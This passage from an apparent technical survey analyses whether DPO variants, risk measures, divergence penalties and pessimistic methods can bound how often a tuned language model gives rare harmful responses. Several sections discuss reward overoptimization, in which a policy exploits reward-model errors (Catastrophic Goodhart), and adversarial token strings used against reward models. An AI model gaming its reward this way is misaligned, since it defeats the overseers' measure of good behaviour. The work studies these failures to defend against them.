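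Constrained DPO, an older method, relabels the pairs by reward minus a multiple of a safety cost. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, write that the method empirically provides "a safety guarantee to LLMs that is missing in DPO", and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with "explicit safety guarantees". But the safety cost affects the tuned policy only by changing which of two responses in the data counts as better. The rescaling argument therefore applies in full, and neither phrase can mean a tail guarantee for unseen responses.

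### Changing the divergence

DPO's logarithm comes from the KL penalty, so a developer could also try a different penalty. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) study f-divergences, a broad family of penalties that average some function $f$ of the probability ratio over the reference model's responses. For suitable $f$, the resulting loss replaces $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ with the derivative $f'(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. They prove that the loss is the same if the penalty covers only the seen responses. *C2-DPO* gives the corresponding proof for ordinary DPO.

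Pipano and colleagues propose a member of this family called SquaredPO, in which $f'(t) = (\log t)/t$. Multiplying both probabilities by a constant now does change the loss. However, the loss still depends only on the difference between two values of $f'$, so adding the same constant to both values leaves it unchanged. We can see the consequence in the three-response example at $\beta = 0.1$, where the two values must differ by 10. Both of these policies minimize the SquaredPO loss:

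| Helpful | Evasive | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.910 | 0.089 | 0.001 |
| 0.087 | 0.055 | 0.858 |

SquaredPO is still useful. It regularizes a preferred response more strongly as that response loses probability, and it reduced likelihood displacement in experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. But this benefit comes from how training proceeds, and the minimizers still include very harmful policies.

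But *C2-DPO* also reports that ordinary DPO drifted less from the reference model at larger values of β, even though nothing in the loss directly penalizes drift on unseen responses. Its experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter model at several values of β and estimated the KL divergence from the reference model using 32 sampled responses to each test prompt. Cherednichenko and Klypa found no such predictable relation between β and divergence for DPO on Llama 3.1, so developers shouldn't rely on it. An average over 32 samples would also reveal little about a response that occurs once in 10,000 samples.

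### The probability of single data responses

A loss can also include the probability of each data response by itself. The simplest such addition is a likelihood term, $-\lambda \log \pi(y^+ \mid x)$, which is the loss used in supervised fine-tuning. Rescaling now changes the loss, because it changes the total probability $s$ of the seen responses. The unseen responses have total probability $1 - s$, so fixing $s$ fixes their total too.

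In the three-response example this works very well. For any given ratio between the helpful and evasive responses, the likelihood term is lowest when they take all the probability, so the harmful response falls to zero. Cherednichenko and Klypa use a gentler term that is smallest when a response keeps its reference probability:

$$\sum_{y \in \{y^+,\, y^-\}} \log \cosh\left(\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right).$$

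This term is 0.07 for policy C and 1.22 for policy D, so it distinguishes the two policies, which no pair-difference term can do. For a task with only a few possible answers, such as "yes" and "no", a term like this can also control the unseen answers.

For ordinary text the cap is empty. Take a response of 200 tokens, and suppose the policy gives every token a probability of 0.8 after the ones before it, which is high. The probability of the whole response is

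$$0.8^{200} \approx 4 \times 10^{-20}.$$

Even if a risk term fixes this number exactly, unseen responses still have almost all of the total probability. For one 200-token response to have a probability of one half, its tokens would need an average probability of about 0.9965. To limit the total probability of unseen responses to one in a million, that average would have to be about 0.999999995, and the model would then produce almost nothing but that response.

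Guo and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to repair DPO. In theory, their full regularizer gives every unlabeled response the same probability ratio, $C$, relative to the reference model. For text, $C$ could barely exceed 1, because unlabeled responses already have nearly all the probability under the reference model. An unlabeled harmful response would therefore be barely more common, at most, than before tuning, which would be a tail guarantee relative to the reference model. But this guarantee requires a source that gives every response some probability, and computing the regularizer requires a sum over all possible responses.

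Guo and colleagues' practical version treats all unseen responses as one "hyper response" and constrains only their total probability. They argue that this loses little, because a fixed total keeps any single response's probability from growing without limit, and nearly all of these responses start out extremely unlikely. This is reassuring about individual responses, but harm can be spread over many of them. The combined probability of harmful responses could rise from one in a million to one in ten without changing the unseen total.

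In practice even this constraint disappears. Guo and colleagues explain in an appendix that the hyper response's probability is so close to one, before and after any small update, that its implicit reward and that reward's gradient are approximately zero. They set the reward to zero in all the experiments they report. The rest of the regularizer acts only on the data responses and, apart from constants, is the same log-cosh penalty that Cherednichenko and Klypa use.

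Both methods nonetheless improve measured behavior. When Guo and colleagues tuned a 6.9-billion-parameter model on the Anthropic-HH dataset, DPO's responses grew much longer during training and their win rate fell, while Guo's method kept length and win rate steady. Cherednichenko and Klypa tested their method on eight model families. The resulting models resisted malicious prompts nearly as well as DPO-trained ones and refused fewer harmless prompts. Since the cap places no actual limit on unseen text, these gains must come from how the network generalizes. The gains are a good reason to use risk terms, but they don't limit how often a particular kind of harm occurs.

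*Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the strength of optimization separately for preferred and rejected responses. Unequal weights on the two logarithms also break the rescaling symmetry, but they still constrain only the probability of particular responses in the data, so the 200-token calculation applies here too.

### Whole next-token distributions

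At each position, a policy computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, including tokens that no response in the data has there. A risk term that uses all of these probabilities can constrain unseen text without sampling. The clearest example is the risk-aware DPO (Ra-DPO) of Zhang and colleagues, which shows that an offline risk term can affect unseen responses.

Ra-DPO starts from a nested risk measure. An ordinary, or static, risk measure looks at the total reward of a finished response. A nested one works backward from the end and applies the risk measure again at every step:

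$$\rho_0\big(G_0 + \rho_1(G_1 + \cdots + \rho_T(G_T))\big),$$

where $G_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\rho_t$ is the risk measure for that step. Suppose that a response has two tokens, and each independently has a 10% chance of costing one unit. The static CVaR at 10% is −1.1, because the worst tenth of outcomes consists mostly of responses with one bad token. The nested CVaR is −2, because it assumes the worst tenth at both steps. Zhang and colleagues choose nested measures partly because they are more conservative, and partly because the best next token then depends only on the text so far.

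At each position, the method maximizes a risk-adjusted advantage, which measures how much better a token is than the policy's usual choice, minus a KL penalty on the next-token distribution. As in DPO, the solution has a closed form, and substituting it into the Bradley-Terry model gives a loss on pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(u - \delta)\big], \qquad \delta = \beta D(x, y^-) - \beta D(x, y^+).$$

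Here $u$ is DPO's usual difference in implicit rewards, and $D$ is what Zhang and colleagues call the sequential risk ratio:

$$D(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Phi_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left(\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x, y^{<t})}{\pi(z \mid x, y^{<t})}\right).$$

Here, $y^{<t}$ is the first $t-1$ tokens of the data response, $z$ ranges over every possible next token, and $\Phi$ is the risk measure. If $\Phi$ is a plain average, each term in the sum is the forward KL divergence between the two next-token distributions.

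Because of the signs in this first version, training can lower the loss by reducing drift along the rejected response, but also by increasing drift along the preferred one. At the first token, the context for both responses is just the prompt, so the two drift terms are equal and cancel. They also cancel at every later position where the two responses have the same text so far. Version 1 therefore puts no limit on how the policy begins its reply.

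The second version gives the risk difference a weight $\alpha$ and blocks the gradient through $D(x, y^+)$. Each training step then reduces drift only along the rejected response. Because that includes the first token, this can limit the probability of even unseen replies. Suppose the reference model opens its reply to a dangerous question with "Sure" one time in 1,000, and the second version keeps the first-token distribution exactly the same. All replies that open with "Sure", seen or unseen, then have a combined probability of one in 1,000.

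A harmful reply can also open with a common word. Once a reply departs from the data, every later token follows a context that appears in no data response, so $D$ has no term for that token. If the policy gives each token of a data response a probability of 0.8, a sampled reply departs from that response at the fifth token on average. A flexible enough policy could match the reference model at every position in the data and still, in nearly every reply, produce harmful text soon after departing.

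Even where $D$ applies, it barely penalizes making rare tokens more common. Suppose a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.011, and every other token loses about 1% of its probability. With a plain average, this change adds only 0.008 to $D$, because the average weights tokens by their reference probability. With CVaR, the penalty is still only about 0.01, because the formula in Zhang and colleagues' appendix averages the largest values, which here belong to the tokens that lost probability.

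Ra-DPO's risk term also measures drift from the reference model rather than harm. If the reference model gives a harmful response 1% of the time, the term discourages lowering that rate to zero as well as raising it. Zhang and colleagues state that their primary goal is to prevent damage to the model's reasoning and decision-making, and that the method may not be fully effective for moderating harmful content or detecting toxicity.

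The Ra-DPO experiments fit that goal. The researchers tuned GPT-2 Large on film reviews and two Pythia models (1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters) on Anthropic-HH. Ra-DPO generally ranked preference pairs about as accurately as the best earlier token-level method, or more accurately, and drifted less. They measured drift along the preferred and rejected responses, which are also the responses used to compute the loss. On AlpacaEval, version 2 of Ra-DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 55.7%, against 44.7% for DPO. None of these results measures how often the models produce rare harmful responses.

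For safety, Zhang and colleagues recommend combining risk measures with methods that model a separate cost for harm. *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this by applying nested risk measures to safety constraints, and it explicitly targets rare but catastrophic behavior. Adding a cost for harm makes the risk term measure the right thing, but a term computed only at positions in the data would still not measure the risk in text that follows once a reply departs from the data.

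### The policy's own samples

The remaining option is to compute the term, such as the reverse KL divergence, on responses that the current policy produces, but the method is then no longer purely offline. Under policy D, nine samples out of ten would be the harmful response, and each would add $\log(0.9/0.001) \approx 6.8$ to the average, so even a small batch would reveal the drift. This is why the hybrid method of Song and colleagues needs samples from the policy but no new labels. A term that measures harm also needs a person or a reward model to score the samples, as in CVaR training on sampled responses.

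Sampling makes every response reachable, but only in proportion to its probability, so training can miss a rare harmful response just as testing can.

A risk measure can also range over reward signals rather than responses. *RVPO* (Montero, 2026) uses a variance penalty to keep training from neglecting any of several reward signals. This can prevent a high helpfulness score from hiding a low safety score on the same response, but controlling the worst responses in the policy's output is a different aim.

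Importance weighting may seem to offer the benefits of sampling without the samples. To estimate the average of some harm score $h$ under the policy, we can average over responses from the data source $\mu$ and correct for the difference in probability:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[h(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, h(y)\right].$$

This equation holds only if $\mu$ gives some probability to every harmful response the policy can produce. Suppose the source produces only the helpful and evasive responses, half the time each, and the policy is D. Their weights are about 0.15 and 0.05, and the estimated rate of harm is zero, although the true rate is 90%. No choice of weights can fix this, because the harmful response never appears in the average.

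The one clue is that the weights average 0.1 instead of 1. This shows that 90% of the policy's probability is on responses the source cannot produce, but not which responses these are or whether they are harmful. A cautious developer could treat all of this missing probability as harmful and penalize it. The penalty would then depend only on the total probability the policy gives to responses the source can produce. If the source is the dataset itself, this amounts to the same cap on total unseen probability as before, and it is just as uninformative for long texts.

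When the source gives the harmful response a small probability, the equation is correct but rarely useful. If that probability is 0.001 and the policy is D, the weight is 900. With 100 responses in the data, the estimated rate of harm is zero about 90% of the time. Otherwise it is at least 9, which is impossible for a rate. The estimate is right on average, but no single dataset of this size produces an estimate close to the true rate of 0.9.

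Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, show that the effect of a risk measure depends on where it is applied. They treat preference tuning as a game between a policy's responses and an opponent's, and they consider risk measures over the prompts, the sampled pairs, the groups of raters or the opponent's responses. They find that a risk measure over prompts or pairs changes the course of training but not the solution for each prompt. This is because their loss is a squared error with a known target, and if a policy brings every error to zero, every risk measure of the errors is also zero.

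Applying a risk measure to the opponent's responses changes the solution. A response that always beats half of its opponents and always loses to the rest has the same average win rate as one that beats every opponent half the time, but its CVaR over the worst half of opponents is 0 rather than 0.5. In the reported experiments, risk-adjusted policies won more often on safety, with no significant loss in the overall preference win rate. But the policy's own responses are still simply averaged, so this CVaR does not single out the rare harmful ones.

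If developers using CVaR in this framework take both the response pairs and the opponents from a fixed dataset, the loss depends on the policy only through differences between responses in that dataset, and the rescaling argument applies. If they draw both from the current policy, the loss acts on whatever that policy has begun to produce. The limit on offline risk terms therefore comes from where they are evaluated, not from the risk measure. Even the most severe CVaR over pair losses from the fixed dataset cannot restrain an unseen response, whereas a plain average over the policy's own samples can do so once that response has become common.

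## Bounds on rare harm from staying close to the reference model

A KL penalty computed on the policy's own samples keeps the policy close to the reference model. If the reference model rarely gives harmful responses, a policy close to it should rarely give them either. How much harm is still possible depends on how we measure closeness, and the usual measure, KL divergence, allows a lot.

Let ε be the probability that the reference model gives a harmful response, and let p be the probability that the tuned policy does. We can bound p in terms of ε without labeling any responses, because the arguments below apply to any fixed set of responses, seen or unseen.

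### Three bounds

Suppose that the reverse KL divergence is at most K nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Sorting all responses into two groups, harmful and harmless, can only lower the divergence, so

$$K \;\ge\; p\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon} \;\ge\; p\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - \ln 2.$$

The second step drops a term that is never negative and uses the fact that $p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ is at least $-\ln 2$. Rearranging gives

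$$p \le \frac{K+\ln 2}{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

Now suppose instead that the mean probability ratio under the policy, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}]$, is at most C. This is the chi-squared case, because the mean ratio is one plus the chi-squared divergence in its usual definition. Writing H for the set of harmful responses, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$p = \sum_{y \in H} \frac{\pi(y)}{\sqrt{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}}\sqrt{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_{y \in H}\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}}\;\sqrt{\sum_{y \in H}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \;\le\; \sqrt{C\varepsilon}.$$

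The strictest condition caps the ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ at $M$ for every response. Summing $\pi(y) \le M\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over the harmful responses gives $p \le M\varepsilon$.

For a reference model that is harmful once in a million responses, the bounds come to:

| Limit | Bound on p | Harm allowed at ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| KL of 1 nat | (K + ln 2) / ln(1/ε) | 12% |
| KL of 10 nats | (K + ln 2) / ln(1/ε) | 77% |
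| Mean ratio of 100 | √(Cε) | 1% |
| Cap of 100 | Mε | 0.01% |

A tighter derivation would not improve these limits much, because a policy that multiplies the probability of every harmful response by the same factor, and shrinks the rest to compensate, comes close to each one. Solving the first inequality exactly for K = 1 gives 9.5% instead of 12%. The difference matters more when K is tiny, because the simple formula never falls below 5% here. The exact version requires a KL divergence of at most 0.000014 nats to keep harm to ten in a million, which would leave almost no room for tuning.

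The bounds also differ in how much a safer reference model helps. If ε falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², the cap bound falls by a factor of a million, the mean-ratio bound by a factor of a thousand, and the KL bound by only a factor of two.

The bounds can differ widely for a single policy. One example is best-of-n sampling, in which a developer draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. This caps the probability of any response at n times its probability under the reference model. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the policy's divergence from the reference model. At n = 100, the formula limits the KL divergence to 3.6 nats and the mean ratio to about 50. The KL limit alone guarantees only that harm is below 31%, and the mean ratio guarantees that it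 is below 0.7%. The cap guarantees that harm is at most 0.01%, even if the reward model ranks harmful responses above all others.

The formula covers a whole family of measures called Rényi divergences. The one of order a is

$$D_a = \frac{1}{a-1}\ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{a-1}\right].$$

As a approaches 1, $D_a$ becomes the KL divergence. At a = 2 it is the logarithm of the mean ratio, and as a goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio. Replacing Cauchy-Schwarz with Hölder's inequality, its generalization, gives $p \le (e^{D_a}\varepsilon)^{(a-1)/a}$. With $e^{D_a} = 100$, the bound on harm is 1% at order 2, 0.1% at order 4 and 0.01% in the limit. So a developer who can't enforce a strict cap on the ratio can still get a tighter bound by penalizing large ratios more heavily.

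### Why a KL limit is weak

KL weights the logarithm of each ratio by how often the policy gives the response, so a huge ratio on an uncommon response adds little to the total. Song and colleagues remark that, under a KL limit of K, a response that the policy gives with probability q can have a ratio as large as about $e^{K/q}$. At K = 1, a response that the policy gives 1% of the time could have a ratio of $e^{100}$, or about 10⁴³. They conclude that bounded KL alone can't guarantee good performance, since an error in the reward can grow exponentially between the reference model and the policy.

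In practice, the KL divergence is often too large for the bound to guarantee anything. If a fraction ε of the reference model's responses are harmful, a policy that gives only those harmful responses, in the same proportions, has a KL divergence of ln(1/ε). For ε = 10⁻⁶ that is 13.8 nats, so any measured value above this is consistent with a policy that is always harmful. Song and colleagues measured 45 and 69 nats after DPO on two small summarization models. At 45 nats, the bound would rule out such a policy only if the reference model gave fewer than about three harmful responses in 10²⁰.

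RLHF with a bounded reward has a tighter limit on harm than its KL divergence alone implies. If the learned reward lies between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the KL divergence of the exact optimum is at most 10 nats, which on its own allows 77% harm. But the optimum also multiplies no response's probability by more than $e^{1/\beta}$, or about 22,000, a limit that Huang and colleagues give for KL regularization in general. The cap bound then limits harm to about 2%, whatever mistakes the reward model makes. This bound weakens quickly as β falls. At β = 0.05 the cap is 485 million, which makes the bound useless. Huang and colleagues show that adding a chi-squared penalty lowers the cap to roughly 1 + 1/β, which is 11 at β = 0.1.

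### Heavy-tailed errors

Limiting how often harm occurs does not limit how severe it is. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the learned reward as the sum of a true utility and an error, and examines whether a KL limit stops a policy from exploiting the error when extreme values are possible.

Whether a small KL divergence from the reference model limits the average reward depends on the tails of the reward distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward under the reference model is heavy-tailed, then for any chosen number and any chosen positive number, some policy has an average reward above the first and a KL divergence below the second. Such a policy can be constructed by raising the total probability of rewards above a high threshold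 t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward, while the KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of one over the original tail probability. For heavy tails that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

For example, suppose the reference model gives a response with reward above t with probability 1/t³, and c is 10. At t = 10,000, the policy gives such responses one time in 1,000, and its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.02 nats. At t = 1,000,000, it gives them one time in 100,000, and the divergence is 0.0003 nats. The average reward rises by about 15 in both cases, because rewards above t average 1.5t. If all of this gain is error, the policy's true utility is no better than the reference model's.

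The same theorem applies to the severity of harm. If severity is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy with almost no KL divergence from that model can have an arbitrarily high average severity, because very rare responses can be harmful enough to dominate the average.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary KL-penalized training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence. They also point out that a bounded reward rules the problem out, and that rewards over a finite set of texts can only approximate a heavy tail. When they scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the Starling 7B reward model, the scores looked roughly normal, and a normal distribution has a light tail.

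They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the highest-reward sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. This is reassuring about gibberish, which the reference model would almost never write, but much less so about ordinary harmful text. If the reference model gives harmful responses once in a million times, a policy can raise that rate to 1% with a KL divergence of just 0.08 nats.

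Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit if that utility has no upper bound and the reward model's error is light-tailed and independent of it. Without independence, light tails are not enough. In one of their examples, the reward model makes errors only on responses of middling quality. Selecting for ever higher rewards then picks out middling responses, because only errors can produce rewards that high.

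Later work has looked for stronger penalties. Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on any Rényi divergence of order above 1 keeps the rise in average reward finite when the tail falls at least as fast as $e^{-t^\theta}$ for some positive θ, up to scale. This includes many heavy tails, but not power laws such as 1/t³. For power laws with finite variance, Cauchy-Schwarz again gives a bound, and the average reward can rise by at most $\sqrt{C-1}$ standard deviations. In the example above, the policy with t = 10,000 has a mean ratio of about a million, so a limit of 100 would exclude it.

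In experiments where Zhang and colleagues deliberately made rewards heavy-tailed or attacked the reward model with adversarial token strings, higher-order penalties limited extreme rewards better than KL did. The gap remains open for KL. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for imperfect reward models, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

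### From average reward to the tail

Most theorems about preference tuning bound regret, the shortfall in average reward against a comparison policy. If that policy always earns the top reward, a regret of 0.001 could come from losing 0.001 on every response, which lowers CVaR at the 0.1% level by 0.001, or from losing 1 on one response in a thousand, which lowers it by 1.

The general factor is 1/α. Pair each outcome Z of the tuned policy with an outcome Z′ of the comparison policy, and let L be the loss from Z′ to Z, counted as zero if Z is better. For any threshold η,

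$$\max(\eta - Z, 0) \le \max(\eta - Z', 0) + L.$$

Putting this into the formula for CVaR gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) \ge \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z') - \frac{\mathbb{E}[L]}{\alpha}.$$

An average loss of 0.001 can therefore lower CVaR by 0.02 at the 5% level and by 1 at the 0.1% level. At the one-in-a-million level, the formula allows a drop of 1,000, so the only real limit on the drop is the worst possible reward.

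Even this assumes that we know the average loss before any gains are subtracted. In regret, gains on ordinary responses can cancel losses on terrible ones. If the comparison policy doesn't always earn the top reward, another policy can have zero regret and still have a far worse tail, as with policies A and B in the opening section.

The guarantee for DPO that Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, state as their baseline has this limitation. It bounds the shortfall in average reward minus the KL penalty by a quantity that scales as

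$$\sqrt{\frac{C_{\max}\, R^2 e^{4R}}{n}},$$

where R is the largest reward, n is the number of pairs, and $C_{\max}$ is the mean ratio of the worst-covered policy that training could produce. With R = 1 and $C_{\max}$ = 100, and ignoring constants and logarithms, a shortfall of 0.001 takes over five billion pairs. That would still allow a one-unit harm in one response per thousand. Viano and colleagues show that accurate ratings of how much better the preferred response is can remove the exponential factor, but the improved guarantee also concerns an average.

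### Learning a risk-averse policy from offline data

A more direct approach is to prove a guarantee for CVaR itself. The relevant theory comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to choose a sequence of actions from recorded runs. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, give a pessimistic algorithm whose CVaR falls short of the best possible by at most about

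$$\frac{H^2}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|}{n}},$$

apart from logarithms and a small rounding error. Here n is the number of recorded runs, H the number of steps in each, and |S| the number of states. $C^*$ measures single-policy coverage, the largest ratio between how often the optimal risk-averse policy takes an action in some state and how often the data source does.

A small α therefore does not require the data to cover every policy, but it does increase the amount of data. Take one step, one state and $C^*$ = 10, and ask for a shortfall of at most 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound requires:

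| CVaR level α | Recorded runs |
|---|---|
| 100% (the plain mean) | 1,000 |
| 5% | 400,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 billion |
| One in a million | 10¹⁵ |

These numbers are sufficient but may not be necessary. Wang and colleagues also prove a general lower bound, but for CVaR it is zero at every level below 75%, so it doesn't show that the data must grow like 1/α². Some growth is still unavoidable. If an action causes harm with probability α, we need about 1/α trials of it to see the harm once, and about $C^*$/α runs if the source takes that action $C^*$ times less often than the target policy. At one in a million, the true requirement is therefore at least millions of runs, and possibly far more. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has the same factor of H/α in its error bounds for an agent that collects its own data, so the factor is not specific to offline learning.

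The entropic risk measure weights bad outcomes exponentially. For this measure, *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) proves that any method needs an amount of data that grows like $e^{\lambda T}$ in the worst case, even under single-policy coverage. Here λ is the degree of risk aversion and T is the effective number of steps. With T = 10, moving from no risk aversion to λ = 1 multiplies the lower bound by 220, and moving to λ = 2 multiplies it by 1.2 million.

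A harm that occurs with probability ε and eliminates the whole reward has much influence on the entropic risk only if λT is around ln(1/ε). The exponential $e^{\lambda T}$ is then about 1/ε, which is roughly the number of trials it takes to see the harm once.

Some of these theorems' assumptions are a poor fit for language models trained on preference data. Preference pairs reveal only differences in reward, but Wang and colleagues assume that the data include the rewards, and Bahrami and colleagues assume that the algorithm knows the reward function. Bahrami and colleagues' algorithm also needs the optimal policy to reach every state with some probability, which is implausible if each partial text is a state. Their risk comes from an environment that responds unpredictably to actions. When a language model writes, the chosen token determines the next state, so all the randomness comes from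 the policy, and a risk measure applied only to the environment's response would have no effect. Wang and colleagues' bound above avoids this problem because it applies CVaR to the total reward of a run, including the policy's randomness.

### Conditions on the three harm bounds

The three harm bounds don't require rewards or labels, but none can guarantee a harm rate below the reference model's. If the reference model answers a certain kind of dangerous question harmfully 1% of the time, a cap of 100 permits a policy that always answers it harmfully.

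The bounds also hold when ε and the measure of closeness are averaged over prompts, but they then limit only the average rate of harm, which can be low even if the policy is always harmful on a few prompts. Suppose the reference model is harmful once in a million times on every prompt. A policy that is always harmful on one prompt in a thousand, and otherwise identical to the reference model, can have an average KL divergence of only 0.014 nats. Its average mean ratio would be about 1,000. A cap that applies to every prompt excludes this policy, but it still limits harm on each prompt only relative to that prompt's ε. The average also assumes a particular mix of prompts, and users who look for weak spots will change that mix.

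To get a number from any of the bounds, we need to know ε or an upper limit on it. If we sample 3,000 responses and all are harmless, that supports a limit of one in a thousand. With that limit, the harm allowed is 10% under a cap of 100, 32% under a mean ratio of 100, and 25% under a KL divergence of 1 nat. Supporting a limit of one in a million by plain sampling would take about three million harmless responses, so the method of estimating ε matters a lot.

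Measuring closeness has a similar problem. Suppose tuning has raised the rate of harmful responses from one in a million to 1% and changed little else. The true mean ratio is about 101, and nearly all of it comes from the harmful responses. A developer who estimates it from 50 samples of the policy has a 61% chance of drawing no harmful response, and would then estimate a mean ratio of about 1. A dependable limit on the ratios therefore has to come from the training method, since a small sample can miss the responses that violate it.

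## Proofs for pessimism about unseen responses

A pessimistic method assigns each response the lowest reward consistent with the data. Responses with little data get low values, so the method does not train the policy to produce them.

To see how this works, suppose that raters score single responses from 0 to 1 instead of comparing two. In the example with a helpful, an evasive and a harmful response, 2,000 samples from the reference model will include the harmful one about twice. Suppose that it gets high scores both times by mistake. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, analyze a simple pessimistic rule for such data. From each response's average score, the rule subtracts the penalty

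$$\sqrt{\frac{4\ln(2A/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of scores for that response, $A$ is the number of possible responses, and $\delta$ is the chance of error we accept. At $\delta$ = 5%, this gives:

| Response | Scores | Average | Penalty | Lowest plausible reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Evasive | 998 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Harmful | 2 | 0.95 | 3.09 | 0 |

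The last column replaces negative values with zero because no reward is below zero. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses the same adjustment. A response with no scores would also get zero.

The harmful response has the highest average reward, but a pessimistic method picks the helpful one because its lowest plausible reward is higher than that of any other response. Barring the 5% chance of error, whichever response the method picks has a true reward of at least 0.56, and the helpful response has a true reward of at most 0.84. So the pick falls short of the helpful response by at most 0.28, twice the helpful response's penalty. This bound doesn't depend on the harmful response's penalty, and would be the same with no data on the harmful response. Pessimism therefore needs coverage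 only of the policy it is meant to match.

Both papers combine this rule with a KL penalty. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy under a reverse KL penalty gives the harmful response 2.1% of the time when the rewards are the plain averages, and less than once in 100,000 responses when they are the lowest plausible values.

Counting scores doesn't work for whole texts, since almost every text appears in the data once or never. A language model needs a form of pessimism that uses information about similar responses to assess each one.

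### Pessimism through an adversarial reward model

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, choose the policy that does best against an adversarial reward model:

$$\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{\eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y_0)\big] - \eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathcal{L}(r)\Big\}.$$

Here $y$ comes from the policy, $y_0$ comes from a fixed baseline policy, $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the reward model's loss on the preference pairs, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the pessimism. The baseline is there because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

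The adversary chooses rewards to make the policy look bad, but $\mathcal{L}(r)$ penalizes rewards that contradict the comparisons. Lowering the reward of an unseen response adds no penalty. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 2 and the baseline always gives the helpful response. An adversary that fits the comparisons as well as possible can give the helpful response a reward of 2, the evasive one 1 and the harmful one 0. Policy D, which is harmful nine times out of ten, then scores 1.83 below the baseline, while policy C scores 0.27 below it.

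Liu and colleagues prove that the shortfall against any comparison policy shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, with a constant that depends on how well the data cover that policy and the baseline. They measure coverage by how much larger the reward model's errors can be on the policy's responses than on the data. A response that is absent from the data can therefore count as covered if every candidate reward model links its reward to the rewards of responses in the data.

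Solving this problem directly would be hard, so Liu and colleagues swap the order of the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed reward model, the best policy then has the same closed form as in DPO, and substituting it leaves a simple loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) - \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(y_0 \mid x)\big].$$

If the baseline produces the preferred responses in the dataset, this is DPO plus the likelihood term from supervised fine-tuning. The term is pessimistic because it leaves less probability for unseen responses, but it only weakly discourages rare harm. If unseen responses gain a total probability of $p$ and the probabilities of seen responses fall proportionally, the average of $-\log\pi(y_0 \mid x)$ rises by about $p$. Raising the probability of harm from one in a million to 1% in this way adds only about 0.01. For long texts, the term also has the limit described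 earlier, because it doesn't control how probability is divided among unseen responses.

### Pessimism through a family of reward models

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) first train an explicit reward model on the pairs. They then train the policy so that the differences between its implicit rewards match the reward model's. This second step doesn't need rater labels, so developers can use many more responses, including samples from the reference model.

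A single reward model can be wrong about responses unlike those in the data. Fisch and colleagues therefore use a family of plausible reward models and maximize the policy's advantage over the reference model under the least favorable one. If one reward model rates a harmful response highly and another rates it poorly, producing that response does not increase this worst-case advantage.

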